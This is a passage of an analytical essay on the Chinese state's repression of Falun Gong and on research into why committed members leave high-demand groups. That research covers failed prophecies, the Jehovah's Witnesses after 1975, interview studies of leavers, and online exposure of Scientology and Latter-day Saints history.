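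After the ban, Li, who had settled in the United States, gave his followers a new duty, "clarifying the truth", which meant telling other people what the government was doing. He taught that those who believed the government's propaganda put their own salvation at risk, so a practitioner who kept quiet was failing to save them. The movement's three principles are truthfulness, compassion and forbearance. Some followers could have taken forbearance as a reason to stay silent, but in January 2001 Li wrote that it did not mean tolerating evil without limit.

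Falun Gong's promise that suffering reduces karma is as hard to disprove as the sacred claims Rappaport described, because no prisoner can discover that his suffering has failed to do so. Like Cao Dai, the doctrine was new but combined ideas that were mostly familiar to its converts. The historians David Ownby and Benjamin Penny, who each wrote a book on the movement, trace these ideas to qigong, Buddhism, Daoism and older Chinese traditions of moral self-improvement.

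### The campaign, step by step

The government spent three months preparing its campaign against Falun Gong. More than 3,000 security agents gathered information on the movement, and on 10 June the Party created the 610 Office, named after its founding date. The office directed the campaign from outside the ordinary legal system.

The mass arrests that began on 20 July targeted Falun Gong leaders and organisers outside the armed forces. Some leaders within the armed forces were already in custody. According to Tong, police detained about 5,600 people that day and released most of them after they wrote a statement of repentance and promised to quit. Tong calculates that the courts, at their normal pace, would have needed more than 30 years to try 2.3 million people.

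The Party therefore sorted followers by rank and by willingness to recant. Ordinary practitioners who withdrew at this stage faced no punishment, and an August circular said that those who had exercised only for their health need not even criticise themselves. Organisers could earn leniency by exposing the movement's secrets. Those who refused to recant lost their Party membership or government posts, and those who planned protests faced prosecution. By October police had detained more than 20,000 people, still under 1% of the lowest plausible estimate of the movement's following.

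Many practitioners stayed anyway, and thousands travelled to Beijing to protest. The government passed a law against "cults" in October 1999 and turned to harsher methods in 2001. That January, five people set themselves on fire in Tiananmen Square. State television identified them as Falun Gong practitioners, but the movement denied it, and some foreign journalists doubted the official account. The coverage still turned many Chinese people against the movement. Later that year, The Washington Post found that central authorities had approved systematic violence to make followers renounce their belief. Cook writes that hundreds of thousands of followers went to labour camps and prisons in the years that followed.

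Officials also put pressure on the people around each follower. The journalist Ian Johnson reported in 2000 that authorities in Shandong province fined local officials for every practitioner from their area who reached Beijing, and that these officials tried to recover the money from practitioners. Employers and neighbourhood committees had to watch known followers, who could lose their jobs, and relatives had good reason to beg them to sign. The state thus used families and employers, who normally make it easier to leave a movement, to penalise followers for staying.

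Detainees who still refused went through what officials called "transformation". Guards kept them awake, beat them, shocked them with electric batons and made them watch films attacking Li. These methods resembled the Chinese programmes from which Lifton had drawn his eight themes, but the state was now using them to remove a new faith.

### Renunciations and their withdrawal

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people renounced Falun Gong, and officials may not have a reliable total either. Cook writes that millions signed pledges under pressure in 1999. Signing shows obedience but is weak evidence of a change in belief, and some people who signed presumably kept meditating at home.

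Withdrawals of renunciations are better documented, though by an interested party. Minghui, a website that followers run from abroad, publishes "solemn declarations" in which people cancel a renunciation they made under duress. It had collected 564,683 by 26 July 2016, an average of about 90 a day over the 17 years since the ban. In the two weeks before that date, it was still publishing between 39 and 148 almost every day.

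Several people told Cook's interviewers that they had posted such declarations, but nobody can authenticate the rest, and someone who signed after two arrests might appear twice. The total equals about a quarter of the original following if that was 2.3 million people, but less than 1% if it was 70 million. It also omits people without access to the blocked website.

These declarations matter more than the number of people who never signed, because they come from followers whom the state had temporarily broken. These followers knew what prison was like and risked going back. The declarations are strong evidence that forced indoctrination doesn't reliably replace one belief with another, and they fit Singer's view that its effects fade once a person leaves the controlled setting. They don't show how often transformation worked, since people who changed their minds for good had no reason to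 write to Minghui.

### How many practise in China now

Tong (2009), in *Revenge of the Forbidden City*, treats the first six years of repression as a success for the state, while Cook calls the movement's survival a "striking failure" of the security apparatus. They differ because Tong looked at the parks, where nobody gathered any more, and at the movement's leaders in China, who were in custody, while Cook tried to count people practising in private.

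Cook estimates that at least 7 to 10 million people in China still practised in 2017, and she reaches this minimum in two ways. The first uses a 2009 plan from Jiangxi province, which set officials a target of keeping the number of "recidivists" within 10% of those who had renounced the practice. She applies 10% to the 70 to 100 million people said to have practised in 1999. But the 10% was one province's target, not a count of people who had actually resumed. The result also depends on the starting figure. If 2.3 million people practised in 1999, the same calculation gives 230,000, which is fewer than half the number of declarations on Minghui.

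Her second method uses Minghui's 2009 claim that about 200,000 secure connections in China were exchanging material with its site. Activists told Freedom House that each connection supplied several dozen followers. At 35 to 50 people per connection, the total would be 7 to 10 million. *Statistics & Evidence*, a page from the movement's information site, estimates 20 to 40 million on the basis that each printing site serves 100 to 200 people, which also requires about 200,000 sites. Neither estimate accounts for followers who receive leaflets from more than one place.

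Freedom House is not neutral about the movement and gave it a religious freedom award in 2001. Cook also cites documents from 2013 in which local officials described a "resurgence" of Falun Gong. They come from an academic article whose co-author, Caylan Ford, is listed in the record of a hearing at the U.S. Congress (2010) as a practitioner and a volunteer for the movement's information centre. Ford's involvement does not make the documents false, but the officials who wrote them may have exaggerated to get a bigger budget. In a review of Tong's *Revenge of the Forbidden City*, Laliberté (2010) warns that each side tends to "belittle or exaggerate" the other's claims.

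Hundreds of thousands of people in China very probably still practise Falun Gong, and several million may. Any more exact estimate relies on a multiplier from someone with a stake in the answer.

### Whether persecution made people more loyal

Followers in China have responded to the ban in three ways. By Cook's figures, about nine in ten of those who practised in 1999 stopped. Others kept exercising at home in secret, which leaves almost no evidence unless the police search the house. A third group kept protesting, first in Tiananmen Square and later by making leaflets, telephoning officials and hanging banners.

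Outsiders know this third group best, mainly because the state prosecutes it. In a set of verdicts that Freedom House collected, all 59 people sentenced in 2016 had been spreading information about the movement. A case from Heilongjiang province shows how followers divide the work. Minghui's *黑龙江七台河市杨树广等五位法轮功学员被非法判刑* (2026) reports that a court sentenced one woman to 18 months for making leaflets. The court gave ten months each to a couple accused of transporting them, a man accused of handing them out and someone who had repaired the woman's computer.

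A ban can make a movement's remaining members look more devoted without changing anyone's devotion, because it drives out the half-hearted, as strange clothes do in Iannaccone's model. Suppose that 1,000 people exercised in a city's parks in June 1999, and that after the ban 850 stopped at once, 100 carried on at home and 50 handed out leaflets. A visitor ten years later would hear about the 50 and might conclude that persecution had made them extraordinarily devoted, even if they had been just as devoted before it.

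Still, filtering doesn't explain everything. Cook found no sign that followers had a political agenda before the crackdown, or even that they criticized the Party. People who had only wanted to exercise and improve their characters later ran secret printing rooms, after Li responded to the ban by extending his doctrine to include a duty to speak out. They may always have been willing to take such risks but had no occasion to before the ban. Lawyers also told Freedom House that numerous people took up the practice long after 1999. These converts knew the danger beforehand and had no earlier sacrifices to justify, but nobody has counted them.

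Filtering therefore probably accounts for most of the difference between the crowd of 1999 and the followers who remain, while persecution changed what the remaining followers did. It is unclear whether persecution also deepened their belief. Taiwan would make a useful comparison because Falun Gong has always been legal there. If a larger share of the people who practised in 1998 were still practising in Taiwan than on the mainland, the ban would on balance have reduced loyalty to the movement. Nobody appears to have collected the figures needed for this comparison.

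Individual cases show how long loyalty lasts better than the totals do. In December 2025, a court in Liaoning province sentenced Lu Suping, 69, and her son Jiang Nan, 45, to six years each, the Indian newspaper Punjab Kesari (2026) reports. Police had beaten Lu after an arrest in 2002, and both she and her son had already served sentences of three years or more following arrests in 2013. Lu has thus kept to the practice for at least 23 years. Kendall Myers spied for Cuba for longer, but Lu has continued through repeated imprisonment, which he only feared while he was spying.

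Reports from 2026 suggest that the campaign continues. Minghui's *七月份中国法轮功学员被迫害情况简报* (2026) says that in July it learned of 58 new prison sentences, 204 detentions and 223 cases of harassment. Minghui's *辽宁九人被非法判刑 七旬夫妇被枉判八年半、九年* (2026) says that in August another Liaoning court sentenced a 71-year-old man to nine years and his 72-year-old wife to eight and a half. The court also sentenced seven others, including a relative who did not practise. Such reports confirm that followers exist and take risks, but the number of arrests also depends on how hard the police are looking. In 2017 Cook saw signs that some local police had lost their enthusiasm, whereas *Falun Gong* (2024), a report from the movement's information site, says that the authorities have since redoubled their efforts. Some defendants are elderly, and if most of the remaining followers learned the exercises in the 1990s, the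 movement in China may eventually die out with them, even though the 610 Office failed to eliminate it.

### Loose organisation and help from abroad

Falun Gong had little that the police could permanently take away. It had no clergy to arrest, no roll of members and no temples, and a person could practise alone with a book. Its followers did not need anyone to appoint them, unlike Caodaists in Vietnam, who could not replace their senior mediums once the government banned séances. Falun Gong was loosely organized but could still coordinate. Tong counted 28,000 practice sites before the ban, and the movement must have had people who could pass on messages to bring more than 10,000 people to Zhongnanhai.

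The ban at first destroyed the network in China, and Tong notes that its 80 websites there went blank. Followers abroad then took over some of its work. Ownby puts the community outside China in the hundreds of thousands. Followers there have supplied new teachings from Li, software for getting past censorship and, through Minghui, a place to publish withdrawals. They also founded The Epoch Times, an American newspaper that attacks the Communist Party and supports Donald Trump. AsiaOne's *US Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* notes that the movement now calls on Chinese people to renounce the Party. This has made it easier for Beijing to describe the movement as political.

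Because of this support, few followers in China have been as isolated as they look. Someone who meditates in secret at home may still read what Li wrote last month. Staying in contact is also dangerous. Associated Press' *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (2026) reports that the American firm Cisco claimed in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web, and that other Cisco presentations described a national system for tracking believers. Followers sued Cisco in 2011. The Supreme Court ended the case in June 2026 by ruling that American law did not allow such claims, so no court decided whether the allegations, which Cisco denies, were true.

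### Li's authority and the dancers of Shen Yun

Critics object that a movement without offices or fees can still have an absolute ruler. Li claims supernatural powers, many followers regard him as nearly a god, and nobody else may add to the doctrine. He teaches that illness comes from karma, and former followers have blamed this for people's refusal of medical treatment. The movement answers that Li is a teacher who takes no donations, that practitioners decide for themselves whether to see a doctor, and that anyone can leave. Cook, citing Ownby and Penny, says scholars have repeatedly found that Falun Gong lacks the attributes of a cult. Ownby calls the Chinese government's use of the label "a red herring". But he was judging a claim used to justify the crackdown, and rejecting that claim doesn't show how much power Li has over those closest to him.

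That question is now before an American court. Followers run Shen Yun, a dance company, from Dragon Springs, the movement's headquarters in New York State. Its performers live much more like full-time members than followers who exercise in a park do. Four former performers, who all joined as teenagers, have sued the company, Li and others for forced labour. 华侨网's *美法院裁定“神韻”強迫勞動、人口販運訴訟繼續審理* (2026) reports that Judge Philip Halpern allowed most of their claims to proceed on 18 August 2026. The site is hostile to the movement and relies on the plaintiffs' lawyers. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true.

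One plaintiff, Chun-Ko Chang, says she joined at about 13 and worked about 90 hours a week for at most $1,000 a month. She and the others say staff took their passports and restricted their contact with outsiders. A musician says that when he decided to leave at 23, Li's wife told him to repay his scholarship. Shen Yun has denied mistreating its performers. It says its young dancers are students on full scholarships who tour as part of their training, and it has blamed Beijing for much of the criticism.

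If the performers are right, Li's organisation has made it hard for them to leave in New York by controlling their housing, schooling and papers. It has never had that kind of control over followers in Liaoning, who could have pleased the police, their employers and probably most of their relatives by giving up Falun Gong.

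## What makes committed followers leave

The most famous study of a failed prophecy concluded that the failure made believers more loyal. This is surprising because a failed prophecy seems like the simplest reason for a committed believer to leave. Anyone can check whether the world ended on the day a prophet named, whereas Li's teaching on karma can't be disproved.

### Festinger and the flood of December 1954

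Dorothy Martin, an Illinois housewife who said she received messages from space beings, announced that a flood would devastate much of North America on 21 December 1954 and that a flying saucer would pick up her followers before it struck. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her group under false pretences, along with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they wrote that her committed followers kept their faith when neither the flood nor the saucer came, and that the group, which had avoided publicity, began to seek it.

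Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other. A man who has lost his job over a prophecy can end the discomfort by giving up the belief, but then he must accept that he lost the job for nothing. Finding an excuse for the prophet may hurt less. The man will find the excuse easier to believe if other people accept it too, so he looks for converts.

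The psychologists did not expect this of every disappointed believer. Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997), in *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, list the five conditions they set:

1. People believe the prediction with deep conviction.
2. They have acted on it in important ways that are hard to undo.
3. It is specific enough for events to disprove it.
4. Undeniable evidence shows that it was wrong.
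5. They have the support of fellow believers.

The fifth condition implies that a believer who faces the failure alone will probably give up the belief. According to the book, several followers who spent that night away from the group gave it up.

### Kelly's search of Festinger's papers

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the observers' notes, which had recently become available in a Michigan archive. He argues that all the book's major claims are false and that the psychologists knew it.

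Their argument holds only if the group hardly recruited before the prophecy failed. But Martin's most important follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had written to more than fifty editors and publishers about the predicted flood. The book says that apparently none of them printed his letter, but Kelly found it in a magazine. Martin had also clashed with the local police about her attempts to win over high-school students. On 18 December, three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote that newspaper coverage had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

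The psychologists also classified similar events differently. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her ideas to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, which they cited as an example of a group making little effort to recruit. They cited her hour-and-a-half lecture to an Air Force sergeant on 18 December as an example of vigorous recruiting.

Riecken influenced the events he was recording. Martin believed he had a high spiritual rank and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to come, Riecken ridiculed her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken begged for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared his doubts were gone. Martin wrote her "Christmas message" only after this, explaining that the group had spread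 so much light that God had spared the world.

Laughead's answer fits the view that past sacrifices keep people committed. But he gave it to a man he revered who had just asked for reassurance, so nobody knows whether he would have said it unprompted.

The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and nobody in charge. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue. She later taught in California and the Southwest as Sister Thedra. Kelly checked 24 volumes of her teachings and found no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message.

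Kelly's evidence is strong on the early recruiting and on the observers' interference. It is weaker on how quickly members stopped believing, because he relies mostly on what people left out of their later writings, and he found no record that Charles or Lillian Laughead ever recanted. Other pressures also helped break up the group. Martin feared that the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children.

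In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas says Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' belief in UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. The three did go on studying messages from aliens together. Kelly replies that this belief was common in their circle and did not depend on Martin's prophecy. Both points can be true, but a leader who needs people to stay and work gains little from former members who still believe in UFOs.

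The psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author defend dissonance theory in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026). They point out that the theory never predicted that belief would always grow stronger or stay that way, and that thousands of later experiments bear on it. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later expressed stronger belief in his divinity. Such experiments may well show that people defend their beliefs, but answering a questionnaire is far easier than staying in a group for years. A commenter in the online discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argued that, if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues are a good example of the theory, because they tried to win converts to their own prediction after it failed.

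### Other groups that named a date

Balch and colleagues ran a fairer test because they did not pose as holy men. They studied a small Baha'i sect in Montana whose leader, the chiropractor Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin on 29 April 1980. His followers built fallout shelters and stocked them with food, and Balch and two students spent the night there with them. The researchers judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

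Jensen reacted as Festinger would have expected, announcing that the prophecy had come true spiritually, sending out press releases and urging his followers to recruit. Most of his followers did not react this way, and the branches in Wyoming and Arkansas disbanded. Jensen and his assistant Neal Chase had made twenty predictions by 1995, and after a run of failures Chase claimed a "100 percent track record". Members meanwhile stopped building shelters and learned to play down each date before it came. The sect probably never had more than 200 members, and in 1994 it had 66 in Montana and fewer than 20 elsewhere.

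A leader has the most to lose by admitting a mistake, which may be why Jensen fits the theory and his followers don't. The followers who stayed did so by taking the predictions less seriously, so they had less at stake with each one.

Some scholars think groups usually survive a failed prediction. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argues that a prediction is only one part of a larger set of beliefs and friendships, so believers can reinterpret it and carry on. He describes the Universal Link, a network of spiritual groups whose members expected a visible event involving atomic energy by Christmas 1967. A year later, one of them wrote that a great release of spiritual energy had taken place, a claim nobody could disprove. But Melton saw no noticeable increase in recruiting.

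Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, reviewed several decades of studies of groups whose prophecies failed. He found that the results were mixed but that many groups survive, for reasons more complicated than Festinger's. In his account, groups respond by recruiting, explaining the failure away, or holding meetings and rituals that reaffirm their faith, though not always all three. They do better if leaders explain the failure quickly, members are together when the date passes, and the doctrine contains plenty besides the prediction.

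In a second article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, Kelly (2025) disputes this conclusion. He argues that researchers overlook groups that vanish, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is the end of the group. He also checked the cases his opponents cited. Of Melton's five examples of survival, two had disintegrated immediately, one had lost many members, and Kelly could not verify what became of another. One of Dawson's survivors, a Canadian group, was already defunct according to Dawson's own source.

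Kelly adds that groups that base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better than those that rely on a leader's own revelations. If he is right, this is one of the few ways in which a doctrine's novelty directly weakens it. A Bible reader whose predicted date fails can blame the calculation and still believe the Bible, but Martin's followers had only Martin's word. However, groups that use the Bible also tend to be older and larger, and their size may have protected them.

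### The Jehovah's Witnesses and 1975

The Jehovah's Witnesses are a large enough group to show how a failed expectation affects membership. In 1966 their publishing body, the Watch Tower Society, calculated that human history would reach 6,000 years in the autumn of 1975. Its leaders never said outright that the world would end then, but many Witnesses expected it to. In 1974 a newsletter praised members who were selling their homes to spend the remaining time preaching.

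The movement counts people as "publishers" only if they report having preached in a given month, so its figures measure activity better than most membership rolls do. The table gives the highest monthly count and the number of baptisms for each year, rounded from the movement's annual reports. The movement's year ends in August, so 1976 is the first year that includes the missed date.

| Year to August | Publishers | Baptisms |
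|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 2,021,000 | 298,000 |
| 1975 | 2,179,000 | 295,000 |
| 1976 | 2,248,000 | 197,000 |
| 1977 | 2,224,000 | 124,000 |
| 1978 | 2,182,000 | 95,000 |
| 1979 | 2,186,000 | 114,000 |
| 1980 | 2,272,000 | 114,000 |

The number of publishers fell by only 3% between 1976 and 1978 and had passed its earlier peak by 1980, although baptisms fell by two-thirds.

Comparing the movement's baptisms with its growth gives an estimate of how many people it lost. In the year to August 1975 it baptised 295,000 people but grew by only 158,000, so about 137,000 must have died or stopped preaching. The same calculation gives between 127,000 and 149,000 for each of the next three years. These figures are rough because people often start preaching before they are baptised. Losses seem to have been lower earlier in the 1970s, but they did not jump when the date passed. The number of people preaching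 fell mainly because the movement no longer attracted enough newcomers to replace the people it was always losing.

Kelly cites two studies of the Witnesses, one on earlier failed dates and one on 1975 in the Netherlands, that found damage to their preaching. Festinger's theory would suggest the opposite about recruiting. Committed members mostly stayed. They still had their families, their congregations and a Bible they trusted, and because the leaders had been cautious, members could say that nobody had really promised anything.

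### Wright's 45 leavers and 45 stayers

Most committed followers leave without a failed prophecy to prompt them. In the 1980s the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God, 15 from each. He also interviewed 45 current members, which is the main strength of his design, because leavers' complaints about, say, tiredness or hypocrisy explain little unless people who stayed complain of them less.

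Wright identified five conditions that keep members in, and argued that people leave when one or more of them breaks down.

| Condition | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| Members have little contact with outsiders | A job, a trip or a family visit puts a member among other people for a while |
| The group controls couples | Two people grow close and begin to put each other first |
| The transformation of the world seems near | Years of work produce no visible success |
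| The group is as warm as a family | Members stop feeling that anyone cares about them |
| Leaders live up to their ideals | A member sees them lie, or break their own rules |

The second condition relates to Kanter's point that rules about sex and marriage can stop couples from putting each other before the community. A person in love also has someone to leave with, which makes leaving much easier.

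Some of the people Wright interviewed were troubled by their leaders' morals. One could not understand how Prabhupada, whom followers regarded as sinless, could say that lying and stealing were not wrong. In a separate analysis, Wright and a colleague found that parental disapproval explained more than any other factor why young members left. Parents who disapproved quietly may have been more effective than those who hired a deprogrammer. However, former members who have gone home may remember their parents' opinion as more important than it was.

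The psychologist Arthur Dole, in a review of Wright's book (*Book Review*, 1991), doubted that the people Wright studied were typical. Wright had found the leavers through advertisements on college campuses and through one another, and the movements had given him access to the stayers. Dole also complained that Wright quoted replies selectively and didn't account for all of them, so the five conditions can't be read as a ranking. Dole believed in brainwashing and Wright did not, but Dole's objections are fair regardless.

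Wright's list doesn't include exhaustion as a separate cause, though former members of demanding groups often mention it. Exhaustion alone can't explain why people leave, because those who stay are tired too. It probably combines with the other causes. People who think the world is about to change will put up with 100-hour weeks until they start to suspect that it isn't.

### Jacobs's 40 leavers and their leaders

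The sociologist Janet Jacobs interviewed 40 people who had left groups with a strong central leader and found that they usually detached themselves in two stages. They first fell out with the group, over its rules or the way members treated one another, while still loving the leader. They broke with the leader later, and that was more painful. Their most common complaint about leaders was psychological abuse, such as insults and humiliation. Others said that the leader had rejected them after once seeming to love them unconditionally, or that they had found the leader's affection to be false.

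Jacobs had no comparison group of people who stayed, and she chose groups in which the leader mattered a lot, so her study can't show how often leaders are to blame for departures in general. But the order of the two stages suggests that a distant leader has an advantage, because a follower who never meets the leader can blame local officials for everything that goes wrong.

The psychologist William Chambers and colleagues (1994) surveyed a larger group, 308 former members of many movements, and got a similar list. These people stressed time spent away from the group, disappointment with a leader, and the discovery that someone had manipulated or exploited them. The researchers recruited many of them through organisations that help former members, so the survey probably over-represents people whom a group had hurt.

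Some of these causes would affect a spy more than others. Kendall Myers worked among outsiders from the start, so he had no insulation to lose. A quarrel with his handlers or the loss of his wife would have been far more likely to end his loyalty to Cuba than anything he read in a newspaper.

### When founders die and children grow up

A founder's death seldom empties a movement at once, even if the founder had promised not to die. Joanna Southcott, an English prophet, announced in 1814 that she would give birth to a holy child at the age of 64. She died within months without giving birth. Melton writes that some of her followers left but most stayed, because a disciple told them that God had taken the child straight to heaven. The disciple then predicted the child's return in 1820, and he lost his authority when the child did not appear.

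A leader's death causes more trouble through the succession than through the loss itself. After Sun Myung Moon died in 2012, his widow and two of his sons came to lead rival organisations. Members who had never doubted Moon had to decide which of his relatives to follow, and whichever they chose, somebody they respected told them they were wrong. When Jensen died in 1996, Balch and colleagues expected difficulties for his sect because several influential members disliked Chase. These followers had been loyal to the leader himself, so they could leave his successor without feeling they had betrayed the man they had followed.

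Children change a movement more slowly. They compete with it for their parents' time and money, and parents may tolerate treatment that they would not accept for their children. Many children leave when they grow up, as Barker found in the Unification Church. Leaving can be very hard for them, because their parents and often everyone else they know are members. Their parents may then leave too, though no study seems to have counted how many do.

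### Leaving, losing faith and turning against the group

People can leave a group and still believe its doctrine. In an extreme case, two former members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves after the group's mass suicide. People can also stop believing but stay for the sake of their families. *Understanding Deconversion* (2026), a study of 20 former Jehovah's Witnesses in the UK, examines both why they left the organisation and how their worldviews changed. Many people who leave a group and lose their faith never turn against it.

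The sociologist David Bromley distinguishes three kinds of people who leave by what they do afterwards. Defectors negotiate their departure with the group and mostly keep quiet. Whistle-blowers report specific wrongdoing to an outside authority. Apostates, in his narrow use of the word, join the group's opponents and campaign against it.

Two surveys give some idea of how common hostility is among former members. Wright asked his 45 leavers how they felt about having belonged. Thirty said they were wiser for the experience, four felt duped or brainwashed, three were angry, and eight gave other answers, so about one in six was clearly resentful. In the 1990s the sociologist Massimo Introvigne surveyed former French members of New Acropolis, a philosophical movement with esoteric teachings, and classed a little over a tenth of those who replied as apostates. People who hated the movement may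 have been more likely to reply than others, or less likely. New Acropolis also demanded much less of most members than the groups Wright studied did.

How people leave also affects how they feel about the group. An article by a researcher on minority religions, published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, says that people who leave on bad terms tell a more negative story, and that friends and relatives who disapprove of the group encourage them to stress the bad parts. A movement that wants less criticism from former members therefore has reason to let them leave on good terms. Raymond Franz belonged to the Governing Body of the Jehovah's Witnesses until his colleagues forced him out in 1980, and they expelled him from the religion the following year. In 1983 he published a book about the Governing Body's private debates, including those over prophesied dates that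 had failed.

No survey measures how often leavers inform the authorities. Leavers' feelings about the group are a poor guide, since most angry leavers know nothing that would interest the police, and people may inform out of fear or to get a shorter prison sentence. Among the Scientologists charged over the Washington burglaries, Meisner informed, but none of the nine convicted in 1979 testified against Hubbard. They are too few, and their position was too unusual, to estimate a rate from.

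Even a low rate of informing among agents who leave would be dangerous to a secret network, because one informer can be enough to expose it. Suppose that each agent who leaves has a 10% chance of informing, independently of the others. If ten agents leave over the years, the chance that at least one informs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Elizabeth Bentley was an American courier for Soviet intelligence whose lover and handler, Jacob Golos, died in 1943. She quarrelled with the officers who took over her sources, went to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of people. Moscow had to suspend much of its work in the United States, although most of those she named had stayed loyal or at least silent.

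### Quick causes and slow ones

The least committed people leave within hours of a failed prediction. By Festinger's account, one new follower of Martin left for a drink with her boyfriend on the evening of the first missed rescue and never came back. Recruitment suffers next, as it did among the Witnesses in the same year. Established members leave more slowly, and their departures are harder to tell from ordinary turnover. A new partner can lead someone to leave within weeks or months, and so can seeing firsthand that a leader is a fraud, if no colleague is there to explain it away.

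Lack of success, exhaustion and growing contact with outsiders usually take years to drive followers away, and a second generation takes about twenty years to grow up. These slow causes often lead to a sudden departure that seems to have a trivial cause. The CREST article describes a honeymoon period that gradually fades, after which each person has a different tipping point. Doubts accumulate while marriages, children and broken friendships outside the group make leaving harder, so a member may be unhappy for a long time before leaving over a small quarrel.

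The date of departure is a poor guide to when loyalty ended. The newly married student who walked out on Miss Lee in tears one night went on believing for months, whereas Jacobs's leavers had been withdrawing from their groups long before they broke with their leaders. Members of a commune can notice such a withdrawal at meals and meetings, but a handler who sees an agent twice a year has little chance to. An agent who has lost faith can go on delivering documents until he decides what to do.

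## What the internet did to leaving and to joining

Until the 1990s, members of high-demand groups who had doubts could seldom look into them in private. Critical books existed, but a member had to find one, pay for it and hide it at home. The internet let doubting members read court papers in private and write to former members under a false name. Young religions look especially vulnerable to this scrutiny because their founders left letters, lawsuits and early drafts that critics can scan and post. Many former members believe that open access to criticism breaks loyalty to invented doctrines.

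The internet could make leaving easier in more than one way. A member may learn facts that the group has hidden, or find out that other members share his doubts. Suppose that 30 people in a congregation of 100 privately doubt, but that friends report anyone who admits it. Each of the 30 may think he is the only one, so they all keep quiet. An anonymous forum can let them discover each other, even if it reveals nothing new about the doctrine. Former members who meet online can also offer friendship, advice and sometimes a spare room, which reduces what a member loses by leaving.

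Publishing hidden facts should drive people out quickly. The other two effects should take longer because they depend on enough doubters and former members finding each other.

### Scientology's secrets and its census counts

Scientologists pay for years of courses before the church lets them read its confidential levels. In one of these, Hubbard wrote that a galactic ruler called Xenu brought billions of people to Earth 75 million years ago and blew them up near volcanoes, and that their spirits still cling to living humans. The church warned that the levels could harm unprepared readers. Newspapers summarised the story from court papers in 1985, but few people could see the documents. In 1993 Steven Fishman, whose brainwashing defence had failed in his fraud case, attached copies of several levels to a court declaration. Scientologists reportedly borrowed the file every day so that nobody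 else could read it.

Critics began posting Scientology's secret texts to an online discussion group in late 1994, and a former member, Arnaldo Lerma, posted Fishman's declaration the next year. A church lawyer tried to have the discussion group deleted, and the church sued Lerma and several other critics for copyright infringement. It won against Lerma, who had to pay only $2,500, but lost to the Dutch writer Karin Spaink. By then people in many countries had copied the texts. In 1998 the church gave members software for making personal web pages, which also blocked sites that criticized Scientology.

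If learning hidden facts were enough to break loyalty, the number of Scientologists should have fallen in the late 1990s. National censuses, which Lewis considers an important source on the size of new religions, can show whether it did.

| Country | Early count | Highest count | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 1,488 (1996) | 2,507 (2006) | 1,655 (2021) |
| Canada | 1,525 (2001) | 1,745 (2011) | 1,380 (2021) |
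| England and Wales | 1,781 (2001) | 2,418 (2011) | 1,854 (2021) |
| New Zealand | 219 (1996) | 357 (2006) | 321 (2018) |

In all four countries, the count of Scientologists kept rising for years after the secrets appeared online, then fell. Ortega (2022), a journalist and longtime critic of the church, reports that Canada lost 365 Scientologists in ten years while its population grew by 3.5 million, and that the count fell 23% in England and Wales. Ortega also found that New Zealand's count rose slightly between 2013 and 2018, from 315 to 321, so the decline was not steady everywhere.

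The church rejects such figures, saying that the Australian census did not reflect the growing number of people visiting its churches, according to WWRN's *Scientology numbers going backwards*. Some Scientologists may leave the census question on religion blank, but that would explain the decline only if more of them did so than before.

The falls came after a different kind of criticism. In January 2008 somebody leaked a video of the actor Tom Cruise praising Scientology, and the church demanded that websites remove it. Users of anonymous message boards, who called themselves Anonymous, responded by attacking the church's websites. On 10 February several thousand people, many in masks, protested outside Scientology buildings in dozens of cities. Most had never been Scientologists, so the church could not threaten to cut them off from their families.

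The following year, former Sea Organization officials publicly accused the church's leader of violence. On the last day of 2011 Debbie Cook, who had run the church's main centre in Florida for 17 years, emailed thousands of Scientologists to complain about its constant fundraising. She quoted Hubbard in support and revealed no secret scripture. But her readers learned that someone they respected, who still called herself a Scientologist, shared a complaint many of them had kept to themselves.

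This timing suggests that evidence of other people's doubts mattered more than the story of Xenu. But few homes had internet access in 1995, so the secrets may have taken a decade to reach people. The numbers are also small. England and Wales lost 564 Scientologists between 2011 and 2021, some of whom must have died or moved abroad.

### Latter-day Saints and their church's history

The Latter-day Saints had fewer secrets, but many members knew little of what historians had written about Joseph Smith. Critics spread this material on discussion boards and podcasts in the 2000s. In 2013 a member named Jeremy Runnells posted a long list of questions about topics such as Smith's marriages and translation methods. The list is now known as the CES Letter.

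The church began publishing its own essays on these topics late that year. It acknowledged in them that Smith had dictated while looking at a stone in a hat, and that by careful estimates he had married 30 to 40 women. One was 14, and some already had husbands. The essays made it harder to accuse the church of hiding its past, but they also showed lifelong members that critics had been right about many of the facts.

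John Dehlin, a podcaster who interviewed doubting Mormons, surveyed more than 3,000 people who had lost their belief. About 70% said that studying church history had contributed. But he found them mainly through podcasts, blogs and online groups, where people who had left over history were likely to gather. People who had moved to another state and stopped going to church probably never saw the survey.

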